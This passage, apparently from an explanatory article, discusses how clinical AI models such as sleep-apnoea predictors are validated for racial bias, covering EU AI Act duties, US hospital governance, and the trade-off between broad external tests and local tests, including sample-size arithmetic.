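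The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding law that treats many AI medical devices as high-risk systems. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the manufacturer intends the device for. The instructions must, where appropriate, describe performance for specific groups, and the manufacturer must monitor the device after release. These duties were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of external cohorts or a maximum acceptable performance gap between racial groups, so manufacturers and their assessors still have to judge what is sufficient.

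American hospitals may have to do more of this checking themselves. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, advises their leaders to set up oversight before they deploy a model, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article includes a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, and discusses how well its advice holds up as federal requirements narrow. Contracts could be a practical way to get this information, since a hospital can refuse to buy a model if its maker won't disclose the model's results by race.

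### Broad tests or local tests?

Some researchers want to replace external validation with repeated local tests, a position stated in the full title of *All models are local* (2023). In Zvuloni and colleagues' summary of the case, external cohorts can't cover every hospital, and they can't show whether a model is useful or fair where doctors use its output to choose particular tests and treatments. Data also change when a hospital updates its record system or clinical practice. On this view, a model that works well in the hospital that built it hasn't failed just because it works badly elsewhere.

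*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also criticises journals that require an external validation of every new model. This rule may encourage researchers to publish one favourable result from a single place and not report the others.

One reason to test a model broadly, and not only locally, is that few hospitals could test enough people to check it in their smallest racial groups. The same paper cites a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome category. Where a tenth of people have apnoea, that means PSG for 1,000 to 2,000 people. To reach the same numbers within a racial group that makes up 5% of its patients, a hospital would need to test 20,000 to 40,000 patients.

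Local tests can also miss errors that depend on local conditions. A model that identifies severe patients by the clinic's amplifier will pass tests in that clinic but may fail in an external cohort with different equipment. A watch or other device sold directly to the public may have no local site to test it.

It is reasonable to require tests in several varied cohorts, with results reported for each cohort and racial group, before a model goes on sale, and a smaller local check before each clinic relies on it. A clinic where a tenth of patients have apnoea could use a sample of 200 to estimate the true rate to within about four percentage points, then compare that estimate with the model's average prediction. This comparison would detect an error as large as the one in Nigeria, but not a racial gap of a few percentage points.
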